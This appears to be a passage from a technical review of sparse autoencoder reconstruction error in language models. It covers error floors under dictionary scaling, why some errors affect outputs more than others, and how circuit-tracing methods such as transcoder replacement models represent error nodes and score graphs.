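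That gain is surprisingly small if the encoder causes most of the nonlinear error. The search is greedy and may miss better combinations, so the result isn't conclusive. But the search is also subject to the same limit on active features, and any method that keeps only the 60 best features will drop weaker ones in a nonlinear way. A good part of the "introduced" error could therefore come from the limit itself or from slightly wrong directions in the dictionary, and a better encoder wouldn't fix either problem.

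*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* derives a similar division theoretically. In its model, the training objective favors merging some features and splitting others, even without limits on the encoder, optimization or data. A single-layer ReLU encoder adds another gap, whose size depends on how well a linear function with a cutoff can approximate the ideal rule for switching a feature on.

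Features from earlier parts of the network account for a little more of the error. Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error at layer 20 from the outputs of SAEs on the components that feed into it: layer 19's attention, its MLP, and the residual stream before them. These predicted 6 to 10% of the total error and 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error. The layer-20 SAE's own output predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but this result means less because the error is calculated from that output.

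### Does the error have a floor?

A constant nonlinear error would mean that widening the dictionary can only help so much. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active features, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve with the constants

$$\text{FVU}(d) = 0.186 + 2.708\,d^{-0.317},$$

where $d$ is the number of features in the dictionary. For 16,384 features and for 64 times as many, it gives

$$\text{FVU}(16{,}384) = 0.186 + 0.125 = 0.311,$$
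$$\text{FVU}(1{,}048{,}576) = 0.186 + 0.033 = 0.219.$$

The part of the reconstruction error above the floor halves each time the dictionary gets about 9 times wider. Reducing that part to 0.01 would take roughly 47 million features, and the SAE would still leave almost 20% of the variance unexplained.

This curve levels off above the constant level of the nonlinear error, so some linear error should also remain at very large widths. In the SAE with 16,000 features, nonlinear error was about half of the total error, or very roughly 0.155 of the variance. If it stays at that level, it makes up about 70% of the error at a million features, and linear error of about 0.03 of the variance remains in the limit of large width. Engels and colleagues attribute the remaining linear error to dense structure.

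All of this depends on extending a curve beyond the data. A plain power law with no floor can pass through the same two values, 0.311 and 0.219, and it differs from the curve with a floor by only about 0.01 at 131,072 features, in the middle of the range. At a billion features, the curve with a floor gives an FVU of 0.19, and the one without gives 0.12. Measurements within the range favor a floor, since Gao and colleagues' curves fit better with one, but they would look much the same if the curve instead kept bending slowly past the widest dictionary.

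A control experiment by Gao and colleagues shows how such a bend could arise. They trained SAEs on random Gaussian data with the same number of dimensions as GPT-2 small's activations. According to Shi and colleagues, the error fell as width to the power of about $-0.04$, compared with $-0.26$ for the real activations. A dictionary 64 times wider would cut the error by about two thirds on real activations but by only 15% on Gaussian data. The error from a noise-like component in the activations would look nearly constant over any practical range of widths, although it would still be falling.

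The floor also depends on the number of active features. In Gao and colleagues' fit for GPT-4, going from 32 active features to 256 lowers it only from about 0.20 to 0.17. With the same number of active features, larger language models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly with width.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves a result that counts against a fixed error floor, at least for an idealized SAE. It studies dictionaries that minimize the squared error plus an L1 penalty of $2\lambda$ per unit of activation, without the limits imposed by an encoder. If the dictionary's width is unlimited, the best solution leaves an error of length at most $\lambda$ on every training example. One such solution has a separate feature for each example, much like the useless infinitely wide dictionary that Gao and colleagues described.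 The floor is therefore a forecast for one kind of SAE, at one sparsity and over a range of widths where each feature still has to serve many inputs, rather than a fixed property of the activations.

### Why sparse codes drop spread-out variation

Theory gives firmer support to the idea that dense structure ends up in the error. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an activation with two parts. One is a stable direction with constant strength. The other is random, with its variation spread evenly over $n$ perpendicular directions. This setup is meant to represent written reasoning, where a word like "wait" recurs in many solutions while the wording and order of the steps vary widely.

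They give the SAE a perfect dictionary with exactly one feature for each of these directions, so that any error must come from sparsity. If TopK keeps $K$ features, the share of the random part that it recovers is on average at most

$$\frac{K}{n}\left(2\ln(2n) + 2\right).$$

For a fixed $K$, this goes to zero as $n$ grows. With $K = 60$ and $n = 3{,}500$, close to the number of dimensions in Gemma 2 9B, the bound is 34%. This bound is loose, and a direct calculation for normally distributed strengths gives about 13%. The stable direction survives as long as it is stronger than most of the random ones.

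An L1 penalty has a more drastic effect. If the random part has a typical length of $b$ and the penalty is $\lambda = 0.1b$, the SAE recovers at most 0.3% of the random part's squared length. A single stable direction of length $b$ would keep 95% of its length, because the penalty subtracts only $\lambda/2$ from it.

Ma and colleagues call their model intentionally simplified. Its dictionary has only one feature per direction, whereas real dictionaries are many times wider than the activation. Extra features could point in directions between the original ones and capture several of them at once. Gao and colleagues' Gaussian experiment tests this, and its exponent of $-0.04$ suggests that extra features help very little. The theorem and the experiment are good reasons to think that SAEs would miss dense structure if it exists, but they don't show how much of it language models have.

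### Which features can stay in the error

Which features are missing also follows a pattern. Dorrell derives conditions that an optimal dictionary must satisfy, some of which concern patterns left in the error. A missing feature can stay in the error if, for each feature in the dictionary, the missing one still varies widely while that feature is off. A harsher penalty makes this condition easier to satisfy, so more features can stay in the error.

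A missing feature that is a special case of a learned one does not vary independently of it. Suppose the dictionary has a feature for "dog" but none for "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too. The SAE can then lower its loss by mixing some of the labrador direction into the dog feature, even if the two directions are perpendicular, and an optimal dictionary has to do this. The error should therefore consist mostly of features that vary independently of those in the dictionary.

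The conditions apply to training data. Dorrell took SAEs trained on GPT-2 small's activations for ordinary web text, tested them on other datasets, and found the clearest violations on code. Some features that had responded to formatting in web text responded to whitespace in code, and the error contained patterns that the dictionary could usefully have captured. So the same SAE can leave a different kind of error on a different kind of text, which makes it harder to predict from measurements on web text how well a copy will work elsewhere.

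These conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary with an L1 penalty to be optimal. TopK or JumpReLU SAEs may behave differently.

### Massive activations as a confounder

The massive activations that distort FVU can also change what the error consists of. Delisle and Tan found that TopK SAEs represent the dominant direction with many features that each point partly along it and whose other components cancel out, although one feature would be enough. In three of the models, an SAE with 64 active features used about 63 of them this way on tokens with massive activations. That left about one feature for the rest of the activation, so the error at those tokens may contain common features that the dictionary represents well elsewhere.

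Massive activations probably do not explain the results of Engels and colleagues. Delisle and Tan found that the FVU outside the dominant direction is only 1.02 to 1.05 times the total FVU in Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the two collections that Engels and colleagues used. In Llama 3.1 8B, the massive activations sit mainly at the first position of a text, which Engels and colleagues had discarded. Massive activations also do not account for most of the error in the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained themselves. These SAEs left 12 to 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, and training them without that direction reduced this error by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models.

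### Position in the text

Engels and colleagues discarded the first 200 tokens because Gemma Scope had reported that early tokens are easier to reconstruct, probably because the model has less context to represent there. This effect of position makes published numbers harder to compare. Gao and colleagues used passages of only 64 tokens in all their experiments, so their floor of about 0.20 comes entirely from early positions, while the 0.186 for Gemma 2 9B comes entirely from later ones. The similarity could easily be a coincidence.

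There is little newer evidence on position. *AdaptiveK* (2025) describes an SAE that sets its number of active features according to an estimate of how complex the context is. The cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction stays between 0.954 and 0.957 across positions in contexts of up to 1,024 tokens. But a 0.3% difference in cosine similarity in this range can correspond to a difference of about 7% in squared error, because a similarity of 0.954 means that the error has at least 9.0% of the activation's squared length, and 0.957 means at least 8.4%. Late positions may also still be harder to reconstruct than early ones, since this SAE can use more features where the context is more complex.

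## Why errors of equal size differ in their effect on behavior

The layers after an SAE respond strongly to changes in some directions and hardly at all to changes in others, so two reconstruction errors of the same length can change the output by very different amounts. In GPT-2, an error that adds the same amount to every coordinate has no effect, however large it is, because each attention and MLP block first subtracts the average of its input vector's coordinates, as does the final step that produces the output.

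### The effect on a single behavior

Take a behavior that one number can describe, such as how much higher the model scores "guilty" than "innocent" as the next token. These scores are the logits, which the model converts into probabilities. With the rest of the prompt fixed, the difference between the two logits is a function $b(x)$ of the activation $x$. Inserting an SAE replaces $x$ with $x - e$, where $e$ is the reconstruction error. If the error is small,

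$$b(x - e) - b(x) \approx -\,g \cdot e = -\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert \cos\theta.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of $b$ at $x$, which points in the direction that raises $b$ fastest, and $\theta$ is the angle between $g$ and the error.

To first order, an error at a right angle to the gradient of $b$ leaves $b$ unchanged. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so a random direction in it typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$ with any fixed direction. An error along the gradient therefore changes $b$ about 28 times as much as a typical random error of the same length.

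An SAE usually makes an error at every position in the text, and the effects on $b$ add up. If the errors at 100 positions each shift $b$ by 0.01, up or down at random, the total shift is typically about 0.1. If they all shift it in the same direction, the total is 1.

### Unexplained variance in behavior

The counterpart of FVU for a single behavior is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(b(x) - b(x - e))^2\right]}{\text{Var}[b(x)]} \approx \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(g \cdot e)^2\right]}{\text{Var}[g \cdot x]},$$

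where the right-hand side assumes that the gradient is the same for all inputs.

Suppose an activation varies independently along two directions, with a variance of 9 along the first and 1 along the second. The behavior is $b = 0.1\,x_1 + 1\,x_2$, so its variance is $0.1^2 \times 9 + 1^2 \times 1 = 1.09$. If a dictionary drops one of the directions and always returns its average instead, the two measures disagree sharply:

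| Direction dropped | Activation variance unexplained | Behavioral variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 1/10 = 10% | 1/1.09 ≈ 92% |
| First | 9/10 = 90% | 0.09/1.09 ≈ 8% |

An SAE that could represent only one direction would keep the first, because that gives the lower squared error. The SAE would then explain 90% of the activation but almost none of the behavior.

The effect of an error also depends on which behavior we measure. If the behavior were $x_1$ alone, dropping the second direction would do no harm. A dictionary has one FVU on a given dataset, but the effect of its error has to be measured separately for each behavior.

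A low FVU does limit how much the error can change $b$ in absolute terms. Since $(g \cdot e)^2$ is at most $\lVert g\rVert^2 \lVert e\rVert^2$, the mean squared change in $b$ is at most $\lVert g\rVert^2$ times the mean squared error. When the dictionary drops the second direction, this limit is $1.01 \times 1 = 1.01$, and the actual value is 1. But the variance of $b$ is only 1.09, so the limit is of little use here. It becomes useful when the whole error is small compared with the part of the activation that the behavior depends on, and FVU doesn't measure that part.

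### The effect on all the probabilities

KL divergence covers every possible next token at once, and for small errors it has a similar formula. Suppose the error changes the logit of token $i$ by $\delta_i$. The probability of that token then changes from $p_i$ to

$$q_i = \frac{p_i \exp(\delta_i)}{\sum_j p_j \exp(\delta_j)}.$$

Putting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \ln \sum_j p_j \exp(\delta_j) - \sum_i p_i\,\delta_i \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}_p(\delta),$$

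where $\text{Var}_p$ is the variance of the logit changes when each token counts in proportion to its probability. Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing, and small changes to very unlikely tokens hardly count.

To get back to the activation, let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to $x$. For a small error, $\delta \approx -Je$, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{\top} F e, \qquad F = J^{\top}\left(\text{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\right) J.$$

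$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to each direction of change in the activation. There is no first-order term, because KL divergence is lowest when the error is zero. Doubling a small error therefore quadruples the divergence. Swapping the two sets of probabilities generally changes the KL divergence, but *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) notes that the quadratic term stays the same.

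In the earlier "yes" and "no" example, where the probabilities moved from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4, the formula $\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}_p(\delta)$ gives 0.077 nats, while the true value is 0.092. If the logits had changed by a tenth as much, the formula would have been off by only about 2%.

The formula also works in real models when the changes are small enough. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) made small changes to the activations of 11 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Across 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, the measured divergence was 0.948 to 1.224 times the predicted divergence, with a median of 1.000.

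Ordinary SAE training minimizes $e^{\top}e$, which treats every direction as equally important. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a mismatch between the training objective and the geometry of the model's predictions. The paper uses the mismatch as motivation and does not measure $F$, so it leaves open how much the mismatch matters in practice.

### Are SAE errors unusually harmful?

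In 2024 Wes Gurnee compared how SAE errors and random errors of the same size affect the output of GPT-2 small. Using Joseph Bloom's residual-stream SAEs and about 2 million tokens of text, Gurnee replaced each activation with either its SAE reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the activation.

If the quadratic formula holds, a random error has an average effect of $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert e\rVert^2$ times the average diagonal entry of $F$. The ratio of the SAE error's effect to the random error's effect then measures how much more sensitive the model is to the SAE's errors than to a change in an average direction. Depending on the layer, the SAE's errors caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as random errors of the same size, and they raised cross-entropy roughly 2 to 4 times as much. Gurnee called the SAE's errors pathological and suggested that reducing them further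 might not make SAEs more faithful to the model.

Several simple explanations failed to account for the gap. The whole distribution of KL divergences was higher for the SAE, so a few extreme tokens could not be the cause. Correcting the length of the reconstructions did not remove the gap, which is evidence against shrinkage as the cause. The SAE might also make similar mistakes at every position, and these could build up while random errors partly cancel. Gurnee tested this by changing only one token per text. The effects were smaller, but the SAE's errors still caused more than twice as much divergence at that token as random errors did.

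The difference in harm between SAE errors and random errors of the same size varied a lot from token to token. Gurnee compared individual SAE errors with 500 random errors each and found that many were about as harmful as the random ones, while many others were far more harmful. Tokens with a large difference at one layer tended to have one at other layers too, but they were no rarer than other tokens. For SAEs on attention outputs, the errors were only 0.9 to 1.7 times as harmful as random ones.

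### Rival explanations

Discussion of these results produced an explanation favorable to SAEs. Suppose later layers read features by taking dot products with certain directions and ignore values below some threshold, which would protect them from interference between features. A random error is almost perpendicular to all of these directions, so it changes each value only slightly and the layers filter the changes out. An SAE's error is more likely to lie along a few feature directions and push some values past the threshold. On this view, the greater harm from SAE errors is a sign that the SAE has found the directions the model uses. Gurnee liked the basic argument but thought it predicted that SAE errors would do much more harm than random ones on nearly every token, which the data didn't show.

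A less favorable explanation was that the SAE leaves some features out entirely. Losing a whole feature could easily hurt the output more than adding a little noise to every feature. Gurnee thought something like this was probably happening and attributed it to the L1 penalty, which might remove features that are active on many inputs.

Both accounts accept random directions as a fair comparison, but other commenters doubted this. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random error lies mostly in directions that may have little effect on the model's output. If so, almost any realistic change to the activations would look harmful by comparison, whether or not an SAE caused it.

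### A more realistic baseline

Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, had already compared more realistic directions, though not SAE errors. They moved activations in GPT-2 small either toward an activation from another text or toward a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations. The output started to change after a smaller movement when the target was a real activation. They took this as evidence that the model is especially sensitive to feature directions.

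Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this comparison. Moving an activation toward any other vector also subtracts part of the original activation. This subtraction has a large effect of its own, and an SAE's error need not include it. They therefore added to the original the difference between two other activations, either real ones or random ones with matching covariance. Real and random activations then gave nearly the same results. Heimersheim has since added a note to the earlier post saying he is less confident in its findings on sensitive directions.

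Lee and Heimersheim then repeated Gurnee's test and confirmed that SAE errors do much more harm than random errors spread evenly over all directions. But most of the gap disappeared when they used the new baselines. At layer 6, the SAE's errors caused nearly the same average divergence as random differences with matching covariance. The two were less similar at other layers, and they do not explain the variation.

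A more realistic baseline can be less harmful. In the two-direction example above, an error of length 1 in a random direction changes $b$ by a mean square of 0.505. An error of the same length, divided between the directions in proportion to their variance, changes it by 0.109. In GPT-2, however, the realistic errors had the larger effect. This suggests that the model is, on average, more sensitive to the directions in which activations vary most. That would help ordinary SAE training, which gives priority to high-variance directions.

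The word "pathological" therefore seems too strong for these errors, at least on average. Zaher and colleagues still cited the original finding in 2026, and it is correct if "random" means spread evenly over all directions. But the new baseline changed only what the SAE reconstructions are compared with, not how accurate they are. An error that does as much harm as a random mixture of other activations still makes the output harder to predict. We can also infer little about individual tokens from the agreement in averages, since Gurnee found that the harm varies widely between tokens, and all of this evidence comes from one small model.

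### When errors are too large for the formula

Heimersheim and Mendel also found that the output of GPT-2 small is stable close to a real activation. When they rotated a real activation in a random direction, the KL divergence hardly changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. Artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution had no such plateau. When Lee and Heimersheim stretched SAE errors, the divergence similarly stayed low at first, then rose roughly linearly.

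The quadratic formula describes the middle of a plateau and can badly underestimate the effect of an error that extends past the plateau's edge. It is also hard to know how much a better SAE would help, because making an error smaller might remove nearly all of its effect if the reconstruction returns to the plateau, while the same reduction elsewhere might remove much less.

Plateaus fit the idea that later layers filter out small disturbances, but a list of active features doesn't seem to be enough to produce one. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations from SAE features and copied some of the statistical and geometric properties of real combinations. These activations resembled real ones more closely than simpler mixtures did, but still lacked plateaus. The model's response apparently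 depends on something about how features occur together that these mixtures did not capture.

### Large errors with little effect

An SAE can also devote much of its capacity to variation that the model barely uses. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary SAE with one trained to preserve the model's output and its later activations. It examined the direction with the most variance before layer 10 of GPT-2 small. One cluster of features pointing away from this direction contained 593 features from the ordinary SAE and only 2 from the other.

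The second SAE reconstructed the direction poorly after the first token of a text, with a correlation of 0.262 between the original and reconstructed values. To see whether this mattered, Braun and colleagues replaced the values after the first token with values from other texts. This gave a KL divergence of only 0.01 nats, the lowest among the 30 highest-variance directions.

The direction may well matter at the first token. It is almost exactly the direction of the massive activations there, which supply much of its variance, and the replacement left that token unchanged. Both SAEs also reconstructed the direction well at that token. The features that the ordinary SAE wastes are therefore the ones it uses to track the direction at other tokens.

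Braun and colleagues found a larger discrepancy between the error's size and its effect at layer 6. An ordinary SAE and one trained only on the model's output both raised the loss by about 0.145 nats. At positions after the first token, the ordinary SAE's reconstructions had on average 92% of the original length, while the other SAE's had 31%. A reconstruction with 31% of the original length has an error at least 69% as long as the original. GPT-2 rescales the residual stream before each block uses it, so later layers can undo part of the shrinkage.

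This tolerance has a limit. When Lee and Heimersheim stretched the errors of such output-trained SAEs, the divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50, then rose steeply. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average.

### Small components with a large effect

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) gives an example of the opposite in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its method, the Jacobian lens, uses a version of the gradient $g$ from the start of this section. For each token in the vocabulary, it estimates how a small change in the activation affects the model's tendency to produce that token now or later, and averages the result over a thousand prompts. This gives one direction per token at each layer.

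In one experiment, the vector for a concept was the model's activation when asked to talk about that concept, minus the average activation for 100 other concepts. A sum of 16 Jacobian-lens directions, used to approximate this vector, accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of its variance.

To compare the two parts, the researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the chosen item for another inside the model. Swapping the small part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the large remainder. Swapping the Jacobian-lens directions did so on 88%. The effect of the remainder fell to zero when the researchers held the relevant lens values fixed in every layer, so even the 5% seems to have depended on these directions.

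The researchers rescaled all the changes to the same length before comparing them. In the original concept vector, the small part is only about a quarter as long as the remainder, so rescaling increased its relative size about fourfold. The experiment therefore shows that the model is much more sensitive to one direction than to the other, but not what share of the effect each part has at its natural size.

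Some of the difference is also by design, since the method selects directions for their effect on the model's output. The remainder matters for other behaviors. Gurnee and colleagues report that when they suppress the lens directions, the model can still write fluently and parse its input, but does worse at more complex reasoning. A researcher predicting grammar would therefore care about different errors from one predicting which sport the model names.

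The lens is approximate. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside assessment that Anthropic requested, states that the lens's directions are probably noisy and that the noise matters more when researchers change activations than when they only read them. The review mentions a reproduction on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B in connection with multi-step factual recall, but does not report a repeat of this comparison between the two parts.

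The worry with SAEs is that their reconstruction error may contain much of the small but influential part of an activation. Gurnee and colleagues found that this part never makes up more than 10% of the activation's total variance, so an SAE could miss all of it and still explain 90% of the variance. Shi and colleagues point out that the experiment doesn't test whether SAE reconstructions preserve this part.

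### Do the two parts of the error do equal harm?

These examples use directions chosen for their unusual effect or lack of effect. An ordinary reconstruction error mixes many directions, so differences in the model's sensitivity to them may partly average out. Engels and colleagues tested this for the linear and nonlinear parts of the error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They inserted the SAE's reconstruction, added back one part of the error at a time, and measured how much of the resulting increase in cross-entropy each part removed.

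Two simple predictions of the result were mostly reasonable, one based on the average length of the part and the other on the share of variance it restored. Adding back the linear part may have helped slightly more than its size suggested.

This fits with Lee and Heimersheim's result that a typical SAE error is about as harmful as a realistic random one of the same length. It also means that the nonlinear part contributes to the increase in loss. Since this part hardly shrinks in wider dictionaries, widening them may leave its contribution in place. However, the test covers only average loss at one layer, and a part with an average effect on loss could still be decisive for a particular behavior.

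### Information that only the error reveals

The error can also contain information that matters to a researcher even if it has little effect on the next token. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (2026) tests whether a model's activations reveal that a particular document was in its fine-tuning data, the extra text used to adapt a model after its main training. It splits each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the error, then trains a separate detector on each part.

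In experiments with Pythia models, detection was worse from the reconstruction than from the full activation, and the error contained much of the missing signal. Detection was better from the error than from the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and SAE, which covered six model architectures. The length of the activations, the length of the documents and the words in them did not explain the difference.

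One plausible reason is that an SAE trained before fine-tuning had no chance to learn directions that fine-tuning makes important. Whatever the cause, someone looking only at the active features could miss evidence that the model had seen a document before. That could matter for predicting the model's behavior, because a model may continue a familiar document word for word.

But a detector can pick up information that the model doesn't use. Detection requires the error to differ between familiar and unfamiliar documents, and an effect on the output also requires later layers to respond to that difference. The study shows that the error contains the signal, but researchers would have to remove or alter the signal to find out whether it changes the model's output.

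## How circuit tracing represents the error

Researchers can test whether a model uses what is in the reconstruction error by removing the error and measuring how the output changes. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) made this possible in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. Since an activation equals its reconstruction plus the error, they could rewrite the model as a graph in which each feature and each error is a node. The errors accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance.

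### Removing error nodes from a circuit

A circuit is a part of the graph that accounts for some behavior. Marks and colleagues studied subject–verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do", because the subject is "athlete", not "managers". They paired each text with a version in which the subject was switched between singular and plural. For each node, they estimated how much the model's preference between the two verb forms would change if the node took its value from the other text. Measuring this exactly requires a separate run of the model for every node, so they approximated it by multiplying the change in the node's value by the gradient of the preference, averaged over ten points between the two values. The nodes with the largest effects formed the circuit.

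To test a circuit $C$, they set every node outside it to its average over the dataset and measured the preference $m$ that remained:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}.$$

Here $M$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ is the model with every node set to its average. If the preference for the correct verb is 4 for $M$, 0 for $\emptyset$, and 3 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.75.

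Circuits of fewer than 100 nodes, some of them reconstruction errors, explained most of the model's performance, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. But when Marks and colleagues removed the residual-stream errors, performance fell severely, and even large circuits could not fully recover it. Removing the MLP and attention errors did less damage. A likely reason is that removing a residual-stream error can discard information from any earlier layer, while removing an MLP error discards only part of what one MLP adds.

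The model needed both the features and the errors to perform this task. Removing just a few features from the circuit eliminated its performance, even with every error node left in place.

### What were the errors doing?

A later project repeated the removal test on Gemma 2 2B with the Gemma Scope SAEs. Removing the residual-stream errors again did by far the most damage. The researchers also found that extreme scores can distort average faithfulness, because the denominator is close to zero when the model barely prefers one verb to the other. When they kept only texts on which the model had a clear preference, the average faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of these texts and failed almost completely on the others.

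In this circuit, a series of error nodes at the last token led to a feature for plural subjects in layer 18. The researchers guessed that the errors held intermediate steps in computing such features. They set the residual-stream errors at the last token to their averages in all but the last two layers, which lowered faithfulness to 0.13. They then restored a few dozen important features in layers 18 and 19 to their original values, and faithfulness rose to around 0.8. Losing the errors therefore seems to lower faithfulness mostly by disrupting a small set of features that the errors help to compute.

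This result doesn't establish what the errors contain. Intermediate steps would produce it, but so would ordinary features that the SAEs missed. It could also occur because removing the error leaves an activation unlike any the model normally produces, and later layers work badly on it.

Adding back the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately could test why the error matters. If the nonlinear part alone restored performance, the error might matter mainly because it keeps the activation within a familiar range. If the linear part alone did, missing features would be a better explanation. The project did not run this test, but it found that swapping in errors from the text with the other subject pushed the model toward the other verb. The errors must therefore carry some information about the particular text, so keeping the activation within a familiar range can't be the only reason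 they matter.

### Building a local replacement model

SAE circuits have another limitation. Their edges run through the original nonlinear MLPs, so the weight of an edge is only an approximation. Transcoders make exact weights possible, at least for one prompt. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used this method on Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, for example to trace how a model comes to write "an" because it is about to write "accountant". The local replacement model for a prompt takes five steps:

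1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its internal activity.
2. Replace every MLP with its transcoder.
3. At each layer and token, subtract the transcoder's output from the recorded MLP output, and add the difference back as a constant vector.
4. Freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from each earlier one, at their recorded values.
5. Freeze the normalization denominators. Normalization divides a vector by a measure of its own size, and freezing turns this into division by a fixed number.

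The only nonlinear operations left are the ones that decide whether a feature is active. Everything between one feature and the next is addition and multiplication by fixed numbers, so each direct effect has an exact value. The edge from one feature to another is still the activation of the first times a fixed weight, but the weight now includes paths through the frozen attention. An error node has no activation of its own, only the constant vector $e$ from step 3. Its edge to a feature $t$ is

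$$A_{e \to t} = e^{\top} J\, v_t,$$

where $v_t$ is the direction that feature $t$ reads, and $J$ is the matrix that carries a vector from the error's place in the model to the place where $t$ reads, through the residual stream and the frozen attention. For an output token, $v_t$ is the direction that determines its logit.

A feature's incoming edges add up to its input before the threshold, apart from any bias. If a feature receives 3 and −1 from two earlier features and 0.5 from an error node, its input is 2.5. Without the error, its input would be 2, and the feature would be inactive if its threshold were above 2.

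### Why the output matches exactly

Nothing changes before the first MLP, so the first transcoder receives the same input as the original MLP. If the MLP outputs $y$ and the transcoder outputs $\hat{y}$, adding the constant $y - \hat{y}$ to the transcoder's output gives $y$, and the next layer receives exactly what it received in the original model. The same argument applies at every later layer, up to the output, and also holds for a cross-layer transcoder (CLT).

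Even a transcoder that always returned zero would give an exact match in the final probabilities, because the error nodes would supply each MLP's whole output. An exact match is therefore not evidence that the features explain anything.

The local replacement model also doesn't help forecast a new output. Its constants come from running the original model on the same prompt, so anyone who can build it already knows what the original model predicts. The graph gives an account of how the original model arrived at that prediction, which might suggest what it would do on similar prompts.

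Treating the error as a constant is also why an error node has no incoming edges. In the original model, the error depends on earlier activity. If an earlier feature became stronger, a later MLP and its transcoder would usually respond by different amounts, so the error would change. But the only available formula for this dependence is the MLP minus the transcoder, which is no easier to interpret than the MLP itself. The local replacement model leaves the dependence out, so effects can't be traced back past an error node, and the local replacement model responds differently from the original model when a feature changes.

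Sparse feature circuits allow edges into error nodes because they are computed using gradients through the original model. In the Gemma 2 2B circuit, many of these edges came from other error nodes, so tracing further back did not always lead to anything interpretable.

### Two scores for a graph

Since every local replacement model matches its original, researchers need to know how much of the match depends on the error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores. Both start by taking the absolute value of every edge and rescaling the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is then the product of the edges along it. With the rescaled edges in a matrix $A$, the total strength of all paths between each pair of nodes is

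$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I,$$

where $A^n$ covers the paths with $n$ edges. The influence of a node is the total strength of its paths to the output. If the graph includes several possible output tokens, each counts in proportion to its probability.

The replacement score is the total influence of the prompt's tokens. Every path traced backward from the output ends at a token or an error node, so token influence and error influence add up to 1.

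The completeness score looks at one step at a time. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines it as the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. If a node $t$ has influence $I_t$ and receives a share $\varepsilon_t$ of its input from error nodes, the score is

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t I_t\,(1 - \varepsilon_t)}{\sum_t I_t}.$$

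The sum covers only nodes that have inputs, and the output itself gets a weight of 1.

Consider a graph with one token, one feature, one output and some error. The feature receives 0.8 of its input from the token and 0.2 from error. The output receives 0.7 from the feature, 0.1 directly from the token and 0.2 from error. The scores are

$$\text{replacement} = 0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.66,$$

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.8}{1 + 0.7} = 0.80.$$

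The influence of the errors is $0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.34$, which is one minus the replacement score. Completeness is higher than the replacement score because it gives partial credit. For the output, it counts 80% of the input as explained, even though the feature supplying most of that input is itself partly unexplained. The replacement score counts only explanations that reach all the way back to the prompt.

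### Path length and the two kinds of transcoder

Ameisen and colleagues compared a CLT with per-layer transcoders on their 18-layer model, using 10 million features in each case. The scores below accompany representative graphs of one prompt, and the path lengths accompany graphs of another:

| | Completeness | Replacement | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |
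| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |

At any single step, the two do almost equally well. The large difference in replacement scores seems to come from the number of steps. If a node receives a share $c$ of its input from features or tokens, then a path of $n$ steps avoids the errors with a strength of about $c^n$. Ameisen and colleagues do not make this calculation, but their figures give

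$$0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60, \qquad 0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40,$$

which is close to the reported 0.61 and 0.37. It is rough arithmetic. The share varies from node to node, the prompts differ, and the average path length covers only the paths that do reach a token. Still, it suggests that most of the CLT's advantage comes from shorter paths rather than from smaller errors along them.

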